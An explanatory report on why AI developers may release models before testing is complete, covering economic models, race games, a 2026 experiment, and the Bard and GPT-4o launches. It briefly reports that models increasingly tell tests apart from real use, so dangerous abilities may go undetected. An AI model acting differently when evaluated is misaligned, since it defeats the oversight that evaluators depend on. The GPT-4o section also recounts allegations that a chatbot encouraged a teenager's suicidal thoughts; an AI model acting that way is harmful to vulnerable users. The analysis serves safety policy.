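# Pressure to Release AI Models Too Early: Training Costs, Investors, Rivals and Proposed Commitments

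## Why a finished model is hard to hold back

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, states that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer spends most of that before it knows what the model can do. In 2025 several companies could not rule out through testing that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons, and they added safeguards before release. Safeguards and further tests delay the release when the training money is already spent, investors expect revenue, and a competitor may be weeks away from releasing a similar model.

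Many specialists count this kind of competition among the worst risks from AI. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that makes unsafe releases more likely, tied for the highest average severity. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations carried on as usual. These figures are averaged opinions with no track record of accuracy, and they don't show how competition affects a single decision to release a model.

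### From training run to general release

A training run is the computation that produces a model. It occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, as Bengio and colleagues describe, and engineers then refine the result through further training. They test the model as they go. Some tests are fixed sets of tasks that measure a dangerous ability, such as skill at cyberattacks. In others, called red-teaming, people attack the model to find its weaknesses.

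A developer can start using a model internally before it has finished testing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public did, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Charnock, Moreno and colleagues report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that developers increasingly use unreleased models for AI research, with little outside oversight. Public scrutiny often prompts companies to fix a product once its faults become visible, but according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), models used only internally don't receive that scrutiny.

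In a limited release, the developer gives the model only to selected organisations. A general release opens it to any customer, usually through a website or a paid connection to the developer's computers. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. A company can switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot recall downloaded copies.

Premature deployment means putting a model into use before finishing the tests or safeguards that its developer or outside experts judged necessary. Speed alone does not make a release premature, since a large testing team might complete every planned check in three weeks. A developer that takes eight months still releases prematurely if a required test is outstanding, even if no harm follows. The definition covers internal use as well as sales. It includes the judgment of outside experts because a developer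 under pressure could otherwise shorten its own list of necessary tests and then truthfully report that it had finished them.

### One more month

Suppose a developer has a trained model and must choose between releasing it today and testing it for another month. Let m be the profit it expects to lose by waiting the month. Let H be the monetary value of a possible harm, and d the amount by which a month of testing would reduce the probability of that harm. The developer would pay for only a share, s, of the harm through damages, fines or lost business.

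Now write R for the profit it expects from releasing today, before training costs and harm, C for the cost of training, and p for the probability of harm without further tests. The two choices are worth:

- Release today: R − C − s × p × H
- Wait a month: (R − m) − C − s × (p − d) × H

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves s × d × H − m, so the developer gains by waiting only if **s × d × H > m**. C, the cost of the training run, appears in both lines and cancels, whether it was $10 million or $10 billion. Economists call it a sunk cost because the money is gone whether or not the developer waits.

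An example with invented numbers shows how a firm's interest can part from everyone else's.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Size of the possible harm | $50 billion |
| d | Fall in its probability, from 3% to 2% | 0.01 |
| s | Share of the harm the developer would pay for | 0.1 |
| m | Profit the developer loses by waiting a month | $200 million |

A month of testing spares society an expected loss of d × H, or $500 million. The developer would bear only $50 million of that loss but would give up $200 million by waiting, so it releases the model. Waiting would be better for society. Even if customers lose another $100 million by going without the model for a month, the delay costs at most $300 million and saves $500 million. With these figures, the developer would wait only if it expected to pay for more than 40% of the harm.

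Formal models lead to the same conclusion. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy that can adopt a powerful new technology while it learns whether the technology will cause a disaster. Gradual adoption is best because some uses can't be undone. Firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too fast.

That model assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, however widely they use the technology. Many developers dispute this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the only way to deal with the risks properly is to "ship product and learn". In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), people learn some things through use and others as time passes, but wide use may be irreversible, while waiting keeps open the option of stopping. A limited release is a compromise between wide use and waiting. In *Regulating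 Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the chance of learning something rises with the number of people in a trial. If a small trial teaches nearly as much as a large one, the developer can expose few people and still learn most of what it would from many.

Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic about harm than the rest of society. A developer may therefore release a model early for either of two reasons. It may know the danger but expect others to bear the harm, or it may sincerely think d × H is small. Making the developer pay for all the harm it causes would fix only the first problem.

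The value of d also depends on the quality of the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected. Poor tests weaken society's case for waiting as much as the firm's. If the developer would release the model unchanged whatever the results, d is zero.

### How past spending gets back in

People may still count the training cost when deciding whether to release a model, even though it drops out of the algebra. Executives who approved an expensive run may not want to write it off, and may release a weak or worrying model to have something to show for the money. Psychologists call this the sunk-cost fallacy. How much it affects AI companies has to be judged from the evidence on models that disappointed.

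Debts, however, can make it rational to hurry. A developer may have borrowed to pay for the run, or signed a computing contract that requires monthly payments for years. If it has plenty of cash, it owes those payments whether it releases or waits, so they cancel just as C does. If it is short of cash, a month without new revenue could force it to borrow on bad terms or to default. Only waiting causes that extra cost, so it belongs in m.

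The remaining link between training cost and pressure to release is expected revenue. Developers spend more on a model when they expect it to earn more. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* relays a simplified example from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which each model costs far more than the one before and earns twice its training cost. If each model sells for one year, an assumption added here for the arithmetic, a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in about $170 million a month and one that cost $10 billion brings in about $1.7 billion. The costlier model is harder to hold back only because it is expected to earn more. If its developer stopped expecting that revenue, the $10 billion already spent would be no reason to hurry.

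### Rivals and the price of a month

Competition largely determines whether a delay reduces a developer's total profit or only postpones it. A developer with no rivals could release a model a month late, sell it for just as long, and lose little more than a month's interest. But if a rival is preparing its own release, the model will earn less once that release arrives, so each month of delay uses up part of the short period when the model earns the most.

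GPT-5 illustrates how little time a new model may have to earn money before a rival overtakes it. It was OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that OpenAI's products earned about $2 billion during GPT-5's four months as the main model, after the cost of running them. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. The paper compares such models to infrastructure that loses its value quickly. On its figures, OpenAI earned about half a billion dollars a month, but delaying GPT-5 by a month would have cost less than that because OpenAI would have kept selling its older models.

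Customers adopt better models quickly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software makers reach many models, use of a better model jumps on release and levels off within a few weeks, according to *Demand for LLMs* (2025). Some releases in that study drew users away from existing models, while others added new use without reducing rivals' traffic. Many applications also run several models side by side, which makes it easy to try a rival's product and to return. So m rises most when the coming release is a close substitute and when customers who leave are likely to stay away.

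A rival can also change the other side of the inequality. Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models already pose. Once a competitor has released a model with the same dangerous ability, one developer's restraint prevents less harm, and d falls. Two developers can each make this argument about the other. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe how this leads every company to invest less in safety than it would like, without any of them gaining on the others. Economists have long studied firms that move early to pre-empt a rival, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) applies that theory in an experiment on speed and safety.

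### Investors

Investors add to the pressure to release when they tie funding to growth. Sevilla and colleagues point out that backers of young technology companies value growth above profit, and that even an unprofitable model helps a developer raise funds by demonstrating progress. Delaying a release therefore makes fundraising harder as well as postponing sales.

In another invented case, a developer with annual revenue of $5 billion is about to raise $10 billion. The investors value it at 20 times revenue, or $100 billion including the new money, so they receive 10% of the company. If a month's delay leaves annual revenue at $4.9 billion on the day of the deal, the valuation drops to $98 billion and the investors receive 10.2%. The developer loses about $8 million in revenue for the month, but the extra share it gives the investors is worth about $200 million, enough to double the m in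 the earlier example.

This works only if investors treat the dip as a sign of the business's long-term prospects. Investors who understood and believed the reason for the delay could disregard the dip. Grey and Segerie doubt that investors in public companies are that patient. They argue, but do not measure, that the quarterly demand for progress leaves little room for safety work that takes months.

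### What pushes the other way

Competition does not always make products less safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. In the terms used here, liability and reputation raise s, and customers who will pay for reliability lower m.

Drug companies compete hard to reach the market first, yet Grey and Segerie observe that they rarely compete by cutting safety. Regulators can refuse a drug, courts can award enormous damages, and doctors and patients prefer treatments with a good record. AI developers face weaker versions of these pressures. Customers in particular struggle to judge whether a model is safe, and may choose based on features instead.

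Lawsuits give developers a reason to be careful. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the threat of judgments and settlements can improve their practices, though less dependably than regulation would. But responsibility can be difficult to prove, because a harm may be hard to trace to a design choice and several companies may share the blame. A company also cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth of that damage, however strict the law. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Perversely, the share it can pay shrinks as the possible harm grows. A 2025 proposal on Oxford Law Blogs would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them could not pay, which would also give each a reason to worry about the others' releases.

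Fines may give developers very little extra reason to hold a model back. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that California's S.B. 53 caps penalties at $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A $1 million fine is 0.1% of $1 billion in damage. Insurance might have done more, because insurers can charge careless clients extra, but they have been unwilling to cover AI risks in full. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. That would give investors a reason to want caution as well as growth.

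Customers' habits may also make it easier for a developer to wait. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) presents request data showing that older versions of downloadable models remain in use alongside newer ones. A business that has thoroughly tested one version may see no reason to switch, and a developer with many such customers would lose fewer of them by waiting. However, the data are a single snapshot, so they cannot show how quickly customers replace a model.

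### Cheap to promise, expensive to keep

A developer could try to commit itself before training starts by promising not to release a model that fails a certain safety test. Suppose it expects a 5% chance of failure, which would require six more months of work. With the figures in the table, each month of delay costs the developer $200 million and saves it $50 million, its share of the harm avoided. The net loss is $150 million a month, or $900 million over six months. Before training, the expected cost of the promise is 5% of that, or $45 million. If the promise earns trust worth $100 million from customers, staff and officials, it is worth making.

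Then the model fails. Keeping the promise now costs $900 million for certain, and the developer has already had much of the benefit of making it. If breaking it would cost $300 million in lost trust, the developer is better off breaking it. Economists call this time inconsistency: the best plan at the start is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The developer may have been sincere when it made the promise.

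A failed test may also show that the danger is greater than anyone thought, which makes waiting more valuable. But a developer that pays for only a tenth of the harm counts only a tenth of that added value. In the example, the developer would choose to wait only if a month of extra work cut the probability of harm by more than four percentage points, instead of one.

Outsiders can work all this out in advance, and they will put little trust in a promise they expect the developer to break. A developer that intends to keep its promise therefore has its own reason to want a commitment device, which makes the promise costly or impossible to break later. In the example, the device would have to add more than $600 million to the cost of breaking the promise. The developer might place money with a third party and forfeit it if it releases the model early, or sign contracts that would let customers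 leave in that case. It could also give up the decision to someone else. Guerreiro and colleagues favour a version in which a regulator may first require a limited trial and then decides from the results whether to allow general release.

Most existing promises are less binding. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these frameworks, developers state which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Many frameworks contain if-then commitments, which require stronger safeguards or a halt if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. A framework works as a commitment device only to the extent that breaking it hurts the developer. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to check, before release, a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable.

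Another way to avoid time inconsistency is to choose a rule that nobody will later want to undo. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that a regulator cap how fast a developer may scale up a technology and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that, in their model, the regulator never has reason to abandon this rule. A company's promise could also adjust to evidence, but a developer writing its own rule, with $900 million at stake, can easily mistake a wish to release for new evidence that releasing is safe.

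Commitments also differ in whether they depend on what rivals do. A unilateral commitment binds one developer whatever the others do. It needs nobody's agreement, but it exposes the developer to the full cost of waiting, including the loss of customers who leave. A conditional commitment binds a developer only if its rivals accept or keep the same terms. Suppose $160 million of the $200 million in the example is business lost to competitors. If they all wait too, m falls to $40 million. The developer's share of the harm avoided is still $50 million, so it now gains by waiting, with no change in the law or in its concern for others.

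If one strong competitor stays out of an agreement to delay release, the agreement no longer reduces what the others lose by waiting. A developer that expects this can sign a conditional promise with little risk of having to keep it. Participants also need to know what the others are doing, and internal use of a model is harder to see than a general release. A rival could honour the agreement while using its unreleased model to build the next one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives one reason it might prefer this, which is that keeping its best model off the market also prevents competitors from using it.

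## An experiment on choosing speed over safety in a race

A developer deciding whether to test a model for another month has to guess what its rivals will do, while they guess what it will do. Game theory analyzes such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used game theory in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) to study teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

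### A model of cutting corners to finish first

The model gives each team a random capability, x, between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, y, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − y, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability y and causes a disaster with probability 1 − y.

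A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every team gets a payoff of 0 if there is a disaster. These teams therefore have more reason to be careful than a company that would pay for a tenth of the harm. They still cut corners, because a team's precautions affect the risk only if it wins.

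Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth y × e, so the team gains ε × y × e/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins. In a race of n teams, it wins with probability 1/n, so the added risk is ε/n. The two balance at a safety level of **y = μ/(e × n)**, or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. When safety is less than complete, doubling the number of teams halves it.

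Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity and number of teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, two teams | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| e = 1, five teams | 70% | 75% | 75% |
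| e = 0.5, two teams | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| e = 0.5, five teams | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column, but it can lower the risk when capability matters far more than shortcuts and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to need shortcuts.

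A leader that learns it is far ahead can be careful without losing the race, while one that learns a rival is close behind may not be able to. Which effect of knowing about rivals is stronger depends partly on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the best score always wins. In its model of two competing states, a score 0.2 higher than the rival's might give a 55% or a 98% chance of winning, depending on how decisive small leads are. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge in this model only when small leads nearly settle the race. A slightly better AI model rarely takes the whole market, so on this account openness about progress is more likely to reduce the pressure on developers to rush than to increase it.

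In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) conclude that when the number of competitors exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing towards artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value. They also show that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. These conclusions follow from the paper's assumptions, and people in a real race may behave differently.

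### The rules of the 2026 experiment

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran a simplified race between pairs of people recruited online and published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice and progress.

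- Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
- If both choose Safe, each earns 1 unit, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average.
- The player with the most steps wins 100 units, worth £2. Players who tie split the prize.
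- A winner, or either player in a tie, may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

### One race, round by round

Here is an invented race between Ann and Ben in the 60% version.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Steps so far (Ann, Ben) | Units so far (Ann, Ben) |
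|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5, 1 | 2.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 5.5, 5.5 | 7, 7 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 7, 6.5 | 9.4, 7.6 |

Ann jumps ahead, Ben catches up, and then both choose Unsafe for two rounds. Ben chooses Safe in round 5, which turns out to be the last. Ann wins by half a step and has 109.4 units, but she chose Unsafe in four of the five rounds, so she has a 48% chance of losing them all. On average she would keep 56.9. Ben keeps his 7.6 for certain. If he had chosen Unsafe in round 5, they would have tied, and each would have kept 30.7 on average.

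If both players had played Safe throughout, each would have earned 55 units with no risk. But either could have done better on average by switching to Unsafe only in the final round, because the prize is much larger than the other payments and a lead of half a step is enough to win it. That player would have won 106.4 units with a 12% chance of losing them, an average of 93.6. Even in the 90% version, the average would have been 87.2.

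Two players don't always earn more by both playing safe. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe average 27.2 in the 60% version and 6.8 in the 90% version, but 61.2 in the 10% version, where the risk is small. Unsafe choices in the 10% version therefore don't show that cooperation has failed.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data so that they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. The predictions failed. The pair had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about equally often in both versions (56.4% of the time in the 90% version and 55.8% in the 60% version).

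They also expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict Unsafe choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict how people played.

The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results. Players in that version chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than in the other versions before adjusting for differences between the players. For example, about 69% of players in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

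The other findings are exploratory because the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people, leaving out the first round because nobody had yet seen a rival move. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if a rival had done so in the previous round. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe (its probability divided by that of Safe) by about 1.8. This would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. The estimate applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were about level in the race.

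This is the most robust of the exploratory results, though its size depends on the method. In the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, the coefficient is only 0.282, or about 1.3 times the odds, and narrowly misses significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker. In the fullest regression, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round (p = 0.048). When the researchers left out players' first-round choices, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.113). In simpler regressions, leaders were slightly more likely to play Unsafe. Theory also doesn't always predict that a player who is behind will take more risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a moderately hostile state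 that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

People who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later, with odds about 1.3 times as high in one regression. Temperament could explain this, or an aggressive start could affect how the rest of the race unfolds. The researchers controlled the maximum risk but let the players choose their moves, so they cannot say that one Unsafe move caused the next. Pairing people with a computer that moved at random would be a better test.

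To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who replace low-earning strategies by copying ones that earn more. Some always choose Safe and some always choose Unsafe. Others open with either Safe or Unsafe, then copy the rival's last move. Always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can play Unsafe once, play Safe from then on, and win by half a step at little risk.

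In the simulated 90% version, the most successful strategy plays Safe first and then copies its opponent. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, it finishes half a step behind. Finishing behind protects it from setbacks in this game, since only winners suffer them, but would offer no protection in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a disaster hits the losers too.

### From players to companies

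The players, who were not developers, were 28 or 29 years old on average, had two minutes for each decision and could earn a bonus of at most £5. A company spends months on a release, and its engineers, lawyers and directors may all object.

The risk also fell on the player who took it. A company that expects others to bear most of the harm has less reason to hold back, so the experiment may understate how readily firms would choose speed. But nobody gets hurt in an online game, and an executive who thinks a product could kill people may refuse to release it whatever the profit. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

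A more basic limit is that every player had a rival and played for the same prize. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so their results can't show that competition makes people less careful. To show that, they would have needed some people to play alone or for a smaller prize.

The prize is a poor match for the AI market. A player who finishes half a step behind gets none of the 100 units, whereas a developer that comes second still has customers, many of whom use several companies' models. Players also saw every Unsafe choice their rival made. A developer sees when a competitor releases a model but may never learn which tests it skipped, so it may react to shortcuts the competitor never took.

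Of the experiment's findings, the way players responded to a rival's last move is the most likely to apply to AI developers. People behave similarly in many other repeated games, cooperating with those who cooperate and retaliating against those who don't. If executives do the same, visible restraint by one developer could encourage restraint in another, which is what a conditional commitment relies on. A visibly rushed release could also lead other developers to rush theirs.

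### Races outside AI

Scientists also race, and the quality of their work is sometimes easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, scores each structure on how closely it fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could compare quality without relying on anyone's opinion.

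They analysed 20,434 structures, each the first deposited for its protein or a close relative. They used facts that scientists could have known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how often others would cite each structure. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

The more promising structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race, with a probability of roughly 10% instead of 6%. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner than the 1.8 years it otherwise took to go from collecting the data to depositing the structure. Their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would take a structure from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter.

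Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap arose because important proteins are harder to work on. Allowing for the size and complexity of each structure reduced the gap by only a tenth. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to map as many proteins as possible. Only 19% of those groups' structures had an accompanying publication, against 83% for other laboratories, so being first mattered less to them. Difficult proteins should have been a problem for both kinds of laboratory, but quality fell much more steeply with importance in the ones that competed. The difference suggests that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months.

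That comparison assumes that hidden difficulties affected both kinds of laboratory equally. A survey experiment avoids this assumption. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told them, at random, either that another team was almost certainly working on something similar or that almost certainly no one was. Those with a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a list that included repeating key experiments. Researchers in nine other fields also said they would hurry. The projects were imaginary, and only about a tenth of the structural biologists invited had replied, but the answers are consistent with the behavior recorded in the archive.

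Hill and Stein estimate that improving the rushed structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Other scientists later recovered much of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, but a developer whose model has helped someone cause a disaster can't repair the damage by training a better one.

Losing a race hurts scientists less than they fear. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though the winners received more attention. According to iSchools, an association of university information schools, a survey of 877 structural biologists found that they overestimated both how likely they were to come second and how much it would hurt them. An imagined rival can therefore hurry people as much as a real one. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Albert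 Einstein regretted helping to start the American atomic bomb project, and said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

The public bore the harm from the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Two crashes within five months of each other killed 346 people. Staff of the Democratic majority on the US House Transportation Committee (2020) concluded that Boeing had been under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with a new Airbus, the A320neo. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), they found that this pressure led Boeing to cut costs and try hard to keep to its schedule. The Federal Aviation Administration regulated Boeing's safety, but the staff also found that the agency's managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

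AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* objects that the committee's staff relied heavily on general news coverage, including a New York Times article, for the finding about pressure. A single company's history also doesn't allow the kind of comparison that Hill and Stein could make, so it can't show how Boeing would have built the aircraft without a rival.

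## Launches brought forward and tests cut short, 2023 to 2026

Nobody can observe when a company would have released an AI model if it had no competitors. The best available evidence of a rival's influence would be a release date that the company set before the rival acted and an earlier one that it set afterwards, but companies rarely publish such plans. Most of what outsiders know about the launches of Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.2 comes from anonymous employees, company spokespeople and, for GPT-4o, lawsuits. An earlier date also doesn't prove that a company skipped a test, since a company that has finished its safety checks can release a week early and lose only a week of polishing.

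### Google's Bard, early 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had done much of the research behind such systems but had no comparable consumer product, partly because it was wary of the ethical problems. By December its senior leaders had declared a "code red", an internal emergency. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article reprinted by Insurance Journal, describes what followed, based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees.

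Google scored its products on their readiness for release in several categories. In December, its head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, told the group that upheld the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise to release products faster. She said a product would still need to score 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. Employees also said that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive faults in anything the company called an "experiment". If the leaders were right, the label lowered s, the share of any harm that Google would bear.

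Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Employees who tried it before its release reported that its advice on landing a plane would have led to a crash and that its answers about scuba diving could have killed someone. One wrote "please do not launch" in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, members of Gennai's team warned in a risk evaluation that Bard might harm people and should not be released yet. Gennai overruled them, according to people who knew of the decision, and Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

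Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees agreed that the checks were sufficient and thought Bard was safer than its competitors. Neither account makes clear whether the extra safeguards dealt with the reviewers' objections, and whether the release was premature depends on that.

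There is strong evidence that ChatGPT's release changed Google's behaviour. Google's leaders declared a competitive emergency within weeks, and Gennai discussed lower standards the same month. The documented change was in how good a product had to be. No earlier launch date for Bard has been made public, so nobody can calculate how many weeks of testing Google gave up.

Bard made its most famous mistake in a Google advertisement on Twitter, before the public could use the chatbot. Asked which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about, it gave an answer that contained an error. Olson (2023) reported in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February.

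Investors had two reasons to sell that day, so the fall in Alphabet's shares may not have been only a penalty for rushing. Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023) also attributes the fall to a company event that disappointed investors, who already worried that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. The share price doesn't show how much of the fall came from the error, which was a reason to take more care, and how much came from the fear of falling behind, which was a reason to go faster. The error also reveals little about the model's safety tests, since anyone could have caught it with a web search. Google released Bard the next month anyway, and Bloomberg's reporters described no one outside the company who was harmed by following the chatbot's advice.

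### GPT-4o, May 2024

GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safety checks for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed these checks into a single week to meet a May launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

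A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, conceded the schedule had been tight but said a week was enough to complete the tests. He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team spent the last few weeks rehearsing and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready as soon as the model was. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

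The fallback plan is a better defence than the claim that a week was enough. Cancelling a launch is very expensive, so a company that would have to cancel after a bad result is tempted to explain the result away. OpenAI had planned a cheaper alternative, which was to launch the older version and keep the date and the party.

The plan still depended on someone recognising an alarming result in time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, was told in advance that it would have little time. Even if a team finishes every test, its reviewers may be too rushed to notice what the results mean. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, which would have made it easier to read the results quickly and move on.

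The claim that OpenAI's leaders chose May to beat Google comes from a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to 13 May when he learned that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May. It also alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The Washington Post's reporters did not say why OpenAI's leaders had chosen May.

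The family would have to prove these allegations. Other plaintiffs have since made similar ones, including in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). The Lines complaint adds less support than it seems to, because both complaints rely on the same anonymous remark about the launch party that the Washington Post had published.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's event, which looks suspicious but fits more than one explanation. OpenAI may have brought the model forward by months, as the family alleges. Or it may have planned a spring launch all along and picked the day that would draw the most attention away from Google, which would have shortened testing very little. The preparedness team's account shows that the schedule was already tight in April, but not what the earlier schedule was. An internal plan from early 2024 could settle the matter if one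 comes out in court.

### Did the short test contribute to a death?

Adam Raine's family allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies that the chatbot caused his death. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted his conversations selectively, but does not respond to the claim about rushed testing.

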